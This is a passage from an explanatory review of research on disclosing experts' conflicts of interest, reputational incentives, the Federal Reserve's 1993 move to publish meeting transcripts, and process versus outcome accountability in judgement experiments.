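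Disclosure can also make silence misleading. If a doctor who is known to favour high doses says nothing about the dose, her patient may suspect that she is hiding evidence for a low one. If she is silent only because she doesn't know the right dose, his suspicion will lead him to take too little. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) describes this mechanism and finds that mandatory disclosure hurts the decision maker when the expert's bias is small.

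### How a known bias can become an excuse

These models leave out the advisor's wish to appear competent, which Bourjade and Jullien (2011) include in *The Roles of Reputation and Transparency on the Behavior of Biased Experts*. One of their examples is scientists who advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs, many of whom also consult for drug companies. An expert in their model can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Competent experts find conclusive evidence more often, so an expert who reports that she found nothing damages her reputation.

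How much an expert's reputation suffers when she reports nothing depends on what people know about her bias. Suppose that half of experts are able and find conclusive evidence 80 per cent of the time, while the other half find it 40 per cent of the time. Half of all findings are bad for the drug company. Some experts report everything they find, and an equal number hide every bad finding. An expert who produces evidence has a 67 per cent chance of being able. The table shows the chance that she is able if she reports nothing.

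| What outsiders know about her | Chance that she is able if she reports nothing | Loss compared with producing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| She reports everything | 25% | 42 points |
| She hides bad findings | 43% | 24 points |
| She could be either kind | 36% | 30 points |

If people know that an expert hides bad findings, then when she reports nothing they will suspect that she found something and suppressed it, which suggests that she is competent. Once her bias is revealed, hiding evidence therefore lowers her reputation by 24 points instead of 30, which weakens the deterrent for the expert who most needs it. For the honest expert, the loss rises from 30 points to 42, which might keep her honest if she also has a mild bias.

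Bourjade and Jullien find that experts whose bias is just strong enough to tempt them to withhold evidence report more when outsiders know about the bias, while more biased experts may report less. Whether disclosure brings out more evidence overall therefore depends on how many experts are strongly biased. Bourjade and Jullien also suggest that excluding the most biased experts, as the FDA has done, makes a blank report look worse for everyone who remains, which gives them more reason to report what they find. But the agency may lose some of its best advisers, because people with the most expertise often have the most ties to industry.

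In this model, the agency should always publish the expert's name and whether she produced evidence. She can look able only by producing evidence, so an audience discourages her from hiding it, whereas a doctor in Prat's model can recommend the procedure without any evidence. Consulting a second expert also helps if both reports are public, because the first expert's silence is then less likely to change the decision. If the reports are secret, a second expert weakens the first expert's incentive to reveal evidence, because outsiders cannot tell which of the two found it.

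Pavesi and Scotti find that when experts don't have to prove what they say, a strong reputation can make an expert less honest, because she can sway people more easily and so gains more by misleading them. When conflicts of interest are severe, a decision maker may do better to consult an expert with a weaker reputation.

### Jars of coins

The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. In the experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University acted as advisors or estimators. Each advisor examined a jar of coins closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar from about three feet away for about ten seconds, and guessed its value. They did this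 for six jars, which held $18.16 on average.

Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisors also earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the others earned more when the estimator guessed high. When the experimenters disclosed an advisor's incentive, they printed it in large bold type directly under the suggestion. They also paid advisors to give their own honest estimates privately, so they could measure how much each advisor exaggerated.

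| | Paid for accuracy, disclosed | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average gap between suggestion and private estimate | Less than $1 | $3.32 | More than $7 |

(The averages leave out two suggestions by one advisor, who valued one jar at a cent and another at $4,000.)

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and colleagues say advisors may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount what they say, or because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The advisors' suggestions alone cannot show which reason mattered more.

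The estimators would have had to take an extra $4 off suggestions made with disclosure to cancel out the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues conclude that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the conflict. Biased suggestions made without disclosure were also less harmful than they might seem, because advisors tended to underestimate the jars' value. On average, honest suggestions were $1.68 too low, while biased ones were $2.00 too high without disclosure and $6.00 too high with it.

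People find it hard to ignore a number even when they know it is worthless. In another experiment, which Cain says has not been written up, he and Moore gave 112 students a suggested answer to questions such as how many people live in the United States. The suggestion was 50 per cent too high or 50 per cent too low. Some students learned that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low, and others that it was random. The students' answers moved strongly towards the suggestion, and none of the warnings made a statistically significant difference.

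In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) repeated the test with 97 pairs of people from Pittsburgh. The advisor knew that 409 of the 900 dots in a grid were filled. The recipient saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for guessing the number of filled dots to within ten. The advisor earned $5 if the guess was too high, and $10 if it was at least 100 too high.

| | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
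|---|---|---|
| Average advice, dots above the correct number | 29 | 92 |
| Average guess, dots above the correct number | 14 | 100 |
| Guesses within ten dots | 27.5% | 13.0% |
| Recipient's trust in the advice, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

When the advisor's incentive was secret, recipients guessed about 15 dots below the advice on average. When they knew about the incentive, they did not guess below the advice on average, although they said they trusted it less. Individual guesses varied widely, and the fall in the share of accurate guesses could be due to chance, but the increase in the average guess was statistically significant.

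Real patients may find it even harder to discount advice, because going against a doctor who has just admitted a conflict can feel like accusing her of dishonesty. Sah and Loewenstein cite research in which disclosure reduced trust in advice but increased the pressure to follow it. They add that patients rarely seek second opinions, partly for fear of insulting their doctor. This pressure probably does not explain the results of the dots experiment, because the recipients never met their advisors.

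*Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010), a replication, suggests that disclosure may help when the advisor knows only a little more than the recipient and do harm when she knows much more. A patient who relies less on a knowledgeable doctor loses more useful information along with the bias. Robertson also found that disclosure may hurt people when an advisor has a conflict but still gives sound advice, as happened in most cases. Disclosure helped when an unbiased advisor was also available, although people were poor judges of when they needed one.

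These findings are weak evidence about advisors who have a reputation to protect. The coin advisors were anonymous, and each estimator received a report from a randomly chosen advisor in every round, so no advisor could build up a record. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) makes this point about the earlier research, which found that disclosure backfires in one-off encounters. In most markets, advisors deal with people who can remember bad advice.

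### Advisors who can refuse the conflict

Advisors in these experiments could not avoid their conflicts, but a doctor can turn down a free trip from a drug company. Sah and Loewenstein's other two experiments let advisors choose between earning $5 if the recipient guessed accurately and $10 if the guess was at least 100 dots too high. Some advisors knew that the recipient would learn which they had chosen. The second experiment again used people from Pittsburgh, and the advisors in the third were 248 university alumni.

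| | Experiment 2, no disclosure | Experiment 2, disclosure | Experiment 3, no disclosure | Experiment 3, disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisors who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% | 39% | 16% |
| Average advice, dots above the correct number | 62 | 8 | 57 | 23 |
| Guesses within ten dots | 14% | 35% | 30% | 51% |

Disclosure improved the advice because fewer advisors accepted the conflict. In the third experiment, those who accepted it gave advice about 145 dots too high with or without disclosure. Disclosure didn't make them exaggerate more, perhaps because it is harder to feel entitled to mislead someone when you chose the conflict yourself.

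In the second experiment, advisors who refused the conflict earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it. Most of those who refused gave an ethical reason, such as wanting to be honest. They may have been flattering themselves when they explained their choice, but they did give up money by refusing.

Some advisors in the third experiment could also choose whether to disclose. Giving them this choice worked about as well as requiring disclosure. All 65 who refused the conflict disclosed that they had none, and 11 of the 20 who accepted it disclosed it. The experimenters told recipients when an advisor had chosen not to disclose, but a patient may not notice when a doctor says nothing about drug companies, so compulsory disclosure may matter more in practice.

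Some evidence also comes from the field. After the District of Columbia made drug companies disclose their marketing costs, their spending there, including on gifts to doctors, tended to fall between 2007 and 2010. Sah and Loewenstein note that either the doctors or the companies could have decided to cut back.

Some conflicts come with the job. Robertson quotes a report by the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande on McAllen, Texas, where surgeons increasingly operated on patients with gallstones who might have recovered without surgery, and earned about $700 more each time. A surgeon there could avoid the conflict only by changing how patients or insurers paid her. For conflicts like this, disclosure may only have the effect it had on the coin advisors.

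### Publishing how many advisors lean each way

When advice comes from a panel, an institution can disclose how many members have conflicts without naming them. *Anonymous Accountability*, a working paper that Georgy Lukyanov and Muslim Salakhov completed in September 2026, is about whether a hospital should do this or name the doctors with conflicts.

Each doctor in the model has private evidence about which of two treatments is better. She also leans towards one of them, for example because of a financial tie, and does not know how able she is. She suffers a private loss if she recommends against her leaning, and the size of this loss varies from doctor to doctor. The doctors submit sealed recommendations under their own names without consulting one another. An auditor who knows their leanings then follows a rule announced beforehand, which is to publish each doctor's leaning, only the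 number who lean each way, or nothing about the leanings. Later everyone learns which treatment was better, and the doctors' reputations change accordingly.

Outsiders can learn as much about the right treatment from the number as from the names. Suppose a doctor's evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, and she follows it half of the time when it contradicts her leaning. An outsider should then multiply the odds that the procedure is better by the following amounts for each recommendation.

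| | She leans towards the procedure | She leans towards conservative treatment |
|---|---|---|
| She recommends the procedure | 3/2 | 4 |
| She recommends conservative treatment | 1/4 | 2/3 |

A recommendation against the doctor's leaning is stronger evidence than one in line with it. But in both rows, the figure on the left is 3/8 of the figure on the right. Each additional doctor who leans towards the procedure therefore reduces the odds by the same proportion, whatever she recommended. An outsider who has read the recommendations only needs to know how many of the doctors lean towards the procedure. The theorem holds for a panel of any size, provided that all the doctors follow contrary evidence equally often. It can fail if one leaning distorts advice differently from the other. Lukyanov and Salakhov give an example in which the same two reports favour one answer or the other depending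 on which expert has which leaning.

However, names matter a great deal to the doctors' reputations. Suppose that half of the doctors are able and right 90 per cent of the time, the others are right 70 per cent of the time, and only one in ten follows her evidence when it contradicts her leaning. The table shows, for a doctor whose evidence contradicts her leaning, the probability that other people will give to her being able once they know which treatment was better.

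| | Follows evidence and is right | Follows evidence and is wrong | Follows leaning and is right | Follows leaning and is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leanings named | 56% | 25% | 51% | 49% |
| Leanings secret | 51% | 49% | 51% | 49% |

If a doctor's leaning is public, following it hardly affects her reputation even when she is wrong, because almost any doctor with that leaning would have said the same. Following her evidence can raise or lower her reputation, but leaves it at 50 per cent on average, only 0.3 points higher than if she follows her leaning. If leanings are secret, she has no such excuse, and following her evidence improves her expected reputation by 1.2 points. Disclosing conflicts therefore gives doctors less reason to resist them. If all the doctors follow their evidence, the incentive to do so is the same whether leanings are public or secret.

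Publishing only how many doctors lean towards the procedure can give them even more reason to follow contrary evidence. Suppose that 30 of 50 doctors lean towards it and only 29 recommend it. At least one of them must have gone against her leaning, but nobody knows which. Outsiders have to consider every way of matching the 30 leanings to the named recommendations, so one unexpected recommendation affects how they judge the whole panel. Lukyanov and Salakhov calculated how quickly the reputational reward for following contrary evidence grows when almost all doctors follow their leanings. In very large panels, the rates are in the ratio 1:4:5 for naming each doctor's leaning, keeping the leanings secret and publishing only the number.

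The benefit of this kind of anonymity depends on the size of the panel. With only one doctor, publishing the number is the same as naming her, so the patient gains nothing from anonymity and the figure falls from 5 to 1. The figure is about 2.3 for a panel of three and 4.8 for a panel of fifty. It exceeds the 4 for secrecy only when the panel has at least ten doctors.

A slightly larger reward can determine whether any doctors follow contrary evidence. Suppose that leanings are secret and people expect 10 in every 1,000 doctors with contrary evidence to follow it, but only 9 find it worthwhile. People will then expect fewer to do so, which makes it worthwhile for fewer still, until no doctor follows it. If the hospital names the doctors, only about 2 will find it worthwhile at first. If it publishes the number for a very large panel, about 11 will, so the practice can spread until it stabilises.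 In this example, a panel of 18 is large enough for the practice to spread, but only if the doctors' evidence is right less than about 66 per cent of the time.

Even a few candid doctors can be useful. If 31 members of a large panel recommend the procedure and the hospital reveals that 30 lean towards it, an outsider has some reason to choose the procedure. Without knowing how many lean towards it, he cannot tell whether 31 is more than he should expect. Publishing the number also rewards candour when nobody ever learns which treatment was better. In that case, when almost all the doctors follow their leanings, keeping the leanings secret or naming the doctors who have them provides no such reward, while publishing the number for a large panel still provides a reward of 3 on the same scale. Lukyanov and Salakhov do not show that this reward is enough to keep the doctors honest.

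No experiment has tested these predictions, and the exact figures depend on doctors being equally likely to lean either way. All three rules also have an equilibrium in which every doctor follows her leaning, so the recommendations carry no information about the patient. Lukyanov and Salakhov show that, for a large enough panel, publishing the number would rule out this equilibrium if a few doctors sometimes followed their evidence regardless of what they stood to lose. They compare only three rules, and there may be better ones.

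The doctors in the model also cannot give up their leanings. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, disclosure helped because advisors did not want to admit to a conflict. A doctor whose tie would only be counted in a published total has less reason to turn down a drug company's money. A hospital might do better to name the doctors who could have refused their ties, and publish only a total for doctors whose ties come with the job. The total keeps those doctors anonymous only if outsiders cannot already identify them, for example by looking up a doctor's employer or research funding.

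## What happened when the Federal Reserve's debates became public?

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the main US interest rate and meets about eight times a year. It has seats for seven governors, who work in Washington, and the twelve presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks. All of them join the debate, but only twelve people vote at any one meeting. In 1993 the committee had to open its private debates to the public, so economists can compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they expected the public to read it.

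Fed staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but first they made almost word-for-word transcripts, which they kept. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, describe how this came out in October 1993, when Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. Most members learned about the transcripts on a conference call that month, though at least four had found out earlier. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally extended the rule to future meetings. From November 1993, members could assume the public would eventually read what they said.

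Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress against making the debates public. He said that members needed to test half-formed ideas on each other and to change their minds when they heard a better argument. He feared that if they expected publication, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

### What the transcripts revealed

Before 1993, outsiders could already learn the committee's main action, because the Fed published the decision and each member's vote some weeks after each meeting. The transcripts added what members said before voting. Some of these statements also count as actions in Prat's sense, since a member who argues for a higher rate is making a recommendation to the chairman. But most were reasons, such as forecasts, questions, doubts and replies to colleagues.

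The change also let politicians, financial firms, academic economists and possible future employers read the debates and evaluate the members. Greenspan, the most powerful evaluator, had always heard the whole debate, so members had as much reason to impress him before 1993 as afterwards.

These readers had to wait five years, which is close to Prat's rule of releasing advice only with its results. A regional president serves a renewable five-year term, so by the end of a term the public has read almost nothing she said during it. If publication changed how members behaved, it therefore had to be mainly because they cared about their long-term reputations.

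For these reasons, the episode is not a direct test of Prat's theorem. Nobody has measured whether good central bankers are better at recognising booms than slumps, the kind of lopsided ability that matters in his model. Committee members can also choose how long to prepare, and they may prepare better reasons if they expect people to read them.

### Fewer dissents

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that publishing the Federal Reserve's debates made committee members less willing to voice dissent. Votes alone were a poor measure of dissent because members who argued against Greenspan's proposal often voted for it anyway, so Meade and Stasavage used the transcripts of 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 to identify who had spoken for a different policy. An earlier version of the paper (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reported the effect for dissent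 on both the current interest rate and the "bias", the committee's signal about where the rate might go next.

Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, counted the dissents in Meade's data for the four years before 1993 and the four years after. Each period had 32 meetings, and the counts cover only members who had a vote at the time.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
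|---|---|---|---|
| Dissents in discussion, governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Dissents in discussion, presidents | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Dissents in discussion, total | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| Dissenting votes, governors | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Dissenting votes, presidents | 19 | 11 | −42% |
| Dissenting votes, total | 35 | 13 | −63% |

Voting members disagreed with Greenspan in about 15 per cent of their stated opinions in the earlier period and 8 per cent in the later one. But dissenting votes fell even more sharply, although votes had been public all along. Members who stopped arguing against Greenspan may have stopped voting against him too. The committee may also have been growing more agreeable for other reasons.

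Gardner and Woolley, two political scientists who doubt that publication did much harm, suggest other explanations. New members with moderate views joined the committee during these years, and Greenspan may have worked harder to secure agreement. They also note that disagreement was already low. An easier economy is a less likely explanation, since Swank and colleagues looked at several measures and found no sign that interest-rate decisions had become simpler after 1993.

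A longer comparison helps separate these explanations. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, collected 5,570 recommendations that members made between 1970 and 2008. After controlling for economic forecasts and members' backgrounds, they estimate that governors disagreed with the chairman about 10 percentage points less often once they expected publication. The drop among presidents was much smaller. The gap between the two groups remains after controlling for anything that affected all members at the same meeting, but it could still reflect changes that affected only governors, such as who the US president appointed.

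Publication may also have made the regional presidents pay more attention to readers in their own regions. Their recommendations clearly followed regional unemployment only after 1993. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that a typical president would recommend a rate 0.14 percentage points above the one the committee adopted if regional unemployment was 3 points below the national rate, and 0.14 points below it if regional unemployment was more than 3 points above. Presidents who wanted to please local readers may therefore have disagreed with Greenspan more in some meetings and less in others.

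### Longer speeches and fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues, including Prat, who proved the original theorem, studied how members talked as well as whether they dissented. They followed the 19 members who were serving when the news broke through meetings from 1989 to 1997. Following the same people reduces the risk of mistaking a change in membership for a change in behaviour.

They analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members took turns describing the state of the economy, usually after weeks of preparation. In the policy discussion, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the others responded. Preparation should matter more in the first part, and pressure to agree should be stronger in the second.

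To compare what members talked about, Hansen and colleagues used a topic model. This program finds groups of words that tend to occur together, without being given a list of subjects, and then estimates how much of each member's speech belongs to each group.

The table shows how the average member's contribution changed after November 1993, allowing for recessions, economic uncertainty and a few features of the meetings. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

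| | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | (+9.5%) | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | (−10.0%) | −15.7% |
| Questions asked | (−2.5%) | −29.4% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | (−1.3%) |

In the policy discussion, members spoke for longer but less often, asked fewer questions and cited more figures. They seem to have moved from conversation to prepared speeches, much as Greenspan had feared. But the average member was no less likely to dissent, which seems to contradict the counts in Meade's data. One reason may be that Hansen and colleagues followed only members who were already serving, while the counts include newcomers. They also estimated dissent indirectly. They found which topics members tended to discuss when Meade's data recorded a dissent, then used those topics to predict how likely each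 member was to dissent at each meeting.

Some of the changes in the table may have little to do with members' behaviour. After 1993 the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly to make them easier to follow. If the editors removed brief interruptions, members would appear to make fewer statements even if they talked exactly as before. Editing is a less likely explanation for members' greater use of numbers. But in 1993 the economist John Taylor also published a well-known formula for setting interest rates from inflation and output, which may have made central bankers everywhere more technical.

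Gardner and Woolley studied a longer period, using all the transcripts from 1978 to 2007, and counted sentences containing words and phrases associated with reasoning. The share rose from 14.3 per cent before the change to 18.6 per cent after it, but most of the rise began in 1987, when Greenspan became chairman. Once they allowed for the chairman, economic conditions and other features of the meetings, publication had no significant effect. Members used fewer contractions at first, a sign of more formal speech, but this effect largely faded.

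They conclude that publishing transcripts with a five-year delay did not hurt the committee's deliberation. Their measure is good evidence against the fear that members would stop giving reasons. It is weaker evidence about candour, because a member who has privately decided to go along with Greenspan can still give many reasons for agreeing with him.

### Newcomers and veterans

Hansen and colleagues tested whether concern for reputation caused any of these changes by comparing members with different amounts of experience in the Federal Reserve. In Holmström's theory, career concerns weaken as others learn how able someone is. Outsiders know much more about someone who has worked at the Fed for twenty years than about a newcomer, so newcomers should have changed more if members were protecting their reputations.

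If the economy became harder to interpret and every member cited two more figures per meeting, a simple comparison of meetings before and after 1993 could make publication look like the cause. Comparing newcomers with veterans avoids this error because the difference between them would stay the same. The method also accounts for each member's usual way of speaking and the general effect of gaining experience. It cannot rule out another change around 1993 that affected newcomers more than veterans.

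After the change, the count of numbers a newcomer cited in the economic discussion rose by about four per meeting relative to that of a colleague with twenty more years at the Fed. The average member had cited about eight per meeting before the change. The table gives this and other results as percentages of the average before the change, again with brackets around results that are not significant at the 5 per cent level.

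| Change for newcomers, relative to veterans | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Separate statements | (−6.4%) | −33.7% |
| Questions asked | (−3.3%) | −52.1% |
| Numbers cited | +48.1% | +77.8% |
| Share of speech about data | +24.3% | (+5.6%) |
| Concentration on a few policy topics | (−4.7%) | +8.9% |
| Similarity to the committee's average topics | −7.0% | +5.5% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

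(The similarity figures use one of three measures that Hansen and colleagues tried. The other two agree in the economic discussion, although one only weakly, but show no significant change in the policy discussion.)

In the economic discussion, newcomers brought more data and raised subjects that their colleagues were not discussing. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that newcomers prepared harder, and call it the discipline effect. In the policy discussion, the same newcomers spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and became less likely than veterans to dissent, which Hansen and colleagues attribute to conformity. If both interpretations are right, expecting the public to read their words led newcomers to bring better evidence to the meeting but made them less willing to argue from it.

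The evidence for the two effects is uneven. As a check, Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis on earlier meetings, pretending that the change had happened in October 1990. They found almost no significant effects, as expected if newcomers and veterans were not already diverging. But the estimate for numbers cited in the economic discussion was +47.5 per cent, almost the same as the real one. It was too imprecise to be significant, and they regard it as noise, but it makes the real result for numbers less convincing. The pretend change had no similar effect on the share of speech about data.

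The result on dissent is fragile too. The effect is about three percentage points, and it is no longer significant if the topic model uses 70 topics instead of 40. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's record of who dissented, the effect was in the same direction but not significant. The falls in statements and questions do not depend on the topic model, so they are better evidence that newcomers withdrew from the policy debate, though not necessarily that they hid their opinions.

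Hansen and colleagues then asked which effect was stronger. If newcomers had more useful things to say, other members should have taken up their topics. The researchers measured how closely each member's topics matched what others talked about later, and gave more weight to matches with influential members, much as a search engine ranks a page higher when important pages link to it. Relative to veterans, newcomers' influence on the committee at the next meeting rose by between 0.8 and 5.5 per cent, depending on the measure of similarity, and their influence on Greenspan rose by between 1.6 and 12.4 per cent. The researchers conclude that better preparation outweighed conformity.

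That conclusion depends on what the influence score measures. A newcomer who correctly guesses what Greenspan will want to discuss next month will seem to have influenced him, even if she is only following the committee's usual concerns. Newcomers moved closer to their colleagues' topics in the policy discussion, so conformity could have raised their scores. This objection applies less to the results within a single meeting, because they start from the economic discussion, where newcomers became more distinctive. Those results show a similar gain in influence on the committee but no clear gain in influence on Greenspan. Even real influence may not improve decisions, because a member can persuade her colleagues of something false. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that their finding does not show that US monetary policy improved.

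### Meetings before the meeting

Greenspan had also predicted that members would start to settle matters in private and use the official meeting to announce positions they had already agreed on. Swank and colleagues built a model of how this could happen, with two governors who can easily meet in Washington and a regional president who cannot join them.

Suppose that half of all members are able and always right, while the others guess. Outsiders never learn which policy was right, so they can judge members only by comparing their statements. If all members of a committee of three agree, each has a 64 per cent chance of being able. If one disagrees with the other two, the dissenter's chance falls to 17 per cent, while the others' chances stay at 50 per cent.

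Now suppose that the two governors disagree. If they say so in public, the president will side with one and leave the other isolated. Neither knows which, so each expects a reputation of 33 per cent. If they meet privately first and agree to say the same thing, each can expect 57 per cent, as long as outsiders suspect nothing. Even if outsiders know that governors who disagree in private always oppose a change in public, each can expect 44 per cent, so both still gain from meeting.

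It can also make the decision worse. Suppose the committee should change the interest rate whenever two of the three members favour it. If the governors disagree, the president's opinion should decide. But if the governors have agreed to oppose a change in public, the committee will not change the rate, even when the president and one of the governors privately favour doing so. If the president had also joined the private meeting, the three could have pooled what they knew, just as they could before publication. Outsiders would then have learned from the transcript only that everyone agreed.

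Some evidence suggests that the governors behaved like this. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan visited governors before committee meetings to explain which way he was leaning. Greenspan later did this at a board meeting the day before the committee met, which Meyer described as "a much truer give-and-take" than the committee's formal discussion. The regional presidents did not take part in these discussions. Dissent also fell much more among governors than among presidents, as one would expect from the model.

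Meyer joined three years after the change, so his account cannot show that publication caused these conversations. Greenspan may have had similar conversations with the governors before the change. The arrival of new governors could also explain why governors' dissents fell so much.

Private conversations probably do not explain the differences between newcomers and veterans. When Hansen and colleagues removed all the governors except Greenspan from their analysis, their main results became stronger, so much of the pattern came from the regional presidents, who had fewer chances to talk in advance. The analysis cannot show whether the governors were still debating honestly elsewhere. If they were, the committee lost less candour than the transcripts suggest, but the transcripts also give the public less of the real debate than they seem to.

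### Did the recommendations improve?

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate directly whether members recommended better interest rates, which the evidence above doesn't show. In their model, the economy needs either a higher rate, to restrain a boom, or a lower one, to fight a recession. Members have imperfect information about which it needs. They may be hawks, who worry more about inflation, or doves, who worry more about recessions. Each member wants people to think she is an expert who always knows the right answer.

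They used members' recommendations and the economic forecasts to estimate how accurate each member's information was, which way she leaned and how much she cared about her reputation. They could separate a member's leaning from her concern for her reputation because the same kinds of member had faced both regimes. They then calculated what members would have recommended throughout the period if outsiders had seen every recommendation, and what they would have recommended if outsiders had seen only the committee's decision.

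Transparency usually led to more correct recommendations in recessions, while secrecy usually led to more in booms. When recessions and booms are weighted by how likely each was at each meeting, transparency did better throughout the period. Someone who minds mistakes in recessions and mistakes in booms equally should therefore prefer transparency, but someone much more afraid of inflation might not.

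The main reason in the model is that members curb their biases to protect their reputations. A hawk who recommends a high rate at every meeting does not look like an expert, so when people can see her recommendations, she becomes more willing to support a low one. Likewise, doves become more willing to support a high one. Members also contradicted outsiders' expectations more often under transparency, as Levy's theory of anti-herding predicts, but the harm from this was smaller than the benefit of curbing bias. Prat's theorem does not include this benefit because it assumes an unbiased advisor.

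The estimates rest on strong assumptions. Nobody has an independent record of which recommendation was right at each meeting, so the model estimates it largely from members' recommendations and the Fed staff's forecasts. The model also assumes that members reach their views separately. If they had privately agreed on a common line, as Swank and colleagues suspect, their agreement would tend to make them look more accurate than they were. The model also leaves out preparation, the benefit that Hansen and colleagues emphasise. The two studies therefore support transparency for different reasons, and neither confirms the other's explanation.

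Hansen and colleagues and Iaryczower and colleagues agree about newcomers. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that new members put more weight on their reputations than experienced members do, which supports comparing the two groups. But the studies disagree about governors and regional presidents. Hansen and colleagues suggest that regional presidents may respond more strongly to career concerns, while Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the typical governor cares more about reputation.

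The Bank of England's rate-setting committee developed a habit of debating freely on the first day of its meetings and reading out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues think this could encourage members to prepare without discouraging them from arguing. It also means that outsiders will read the reasons members prepared, but not the debate that may have changed members' minds.

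## Do people judge better when they answer for their reasoning or for their results?

Newcomers at the Federal Reserve seem to have prepared harder once they expected the public to read their arguments. Psychologists have studied this pressure in experiments for decades, and many concluded that people judge better when they have to explain how they decided, and worse when they are judged only on the result. That seems to contradict Prat's model, in which judging a doctor by results alone can keep her honest.

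Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to others. Under process accountability, people answer for how they reached a decision, regardless of the result. Under outcome accountability, they answer only for the result. A head of department who asks a doctor to talk him through the scans is using process accountability. If he looks only at her success rate, he is using outcome accountability.

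### Explaining yourself to someone whose views you don't know

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research, found that the effect of accountability depends heavily on what people know about their audience. People who know the audience's view shift towards it, while people who don't know it think more self-critically, probably because an objection could come from any side. Timing also matters. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) summarises earlier experiments by Tetlock in which accountable people sometimes put their effort into rationalising a decision they had already made. A head of department who wants careful advice should therefore tell the doctor before she reads the scans that he will question her, and keep his own opinion to himself.

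Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared process and outcome accountability in 1996 by asking participants to estimate how likely other people were to hold certain attitudes. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) explains that in experiments of this kind, participants under process accountability expected an interview about how they had made their judgements. Those under outcome accountability knew that the experimenters would compare their answers with a standard, such as a statistical model's predictions, and earned a bonus for doing well. In the 1996 study, process accountability produced better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events people called 70 per cent likely came closer to being true 70 per cent of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates likened outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, who already wants to hit the ball and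 learns nothing from the shout about how to do it.

The benefit depends on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people combined several clues into one judgement. Process accountability consistently led to better judgements than outcome accountability in relatively simple tasks, where each clue could be weighed separately. It had no advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on the others, as when a drug is dangerous only for patients with a particular combination of symptoms. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports no benefit at all.

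Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory comparisons were fair. Participants under process accountability usually did not know what their evaluators considered a good procedure, so they had to think of one they could defend to anybody. But organisations tend to have guidelines, and a doctor can protect herself by following them even when they are poor or do not suit her patient. The experimenters may also have unintentionally treated the two groups differently. Participants interviewed about their reasoning may have felt that somebody valued their opinion, while those who answered for outcomes often got only a bonus.

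People in real jobs also tend to know whom they have to please. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, with staff from several advertising agencies. Some emphasised what was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to, rather than the most accurate information.

### Ten months of forecasting

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), favoured outcome accountability. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 people to one of three kinds of accountability in a forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015. Forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and update their answers at any time. All received the same training, which taught them, for example, to check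 how often similar events had happened before.

The outcome group answered only for accuracy. The process group received a monthly score out of 100 and knew accuracy would not count towards it. Half of the score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other half, trained forecasters outside the experiment rated how useful each written justification was. A hybrid group answered equally for process and accuracy.

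Chang and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If a forecaster gives 75 per cent to the correct one of two answers, she scores 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125. Always saying 50 per cent scores 0.5, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The table shows the scores for the average forecast of each group. For scale, it also shows the probability a forecaster would have to put on the right answer every time to get the same score on questions with two answers.

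| | Brier score (lower is better) | Equivalent probability on the right answer | Readings of a justification that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome accountability | 0.277 | 63% | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% | 9.9% |
| Process accountability | 0.330 | 59% | 10.6% |

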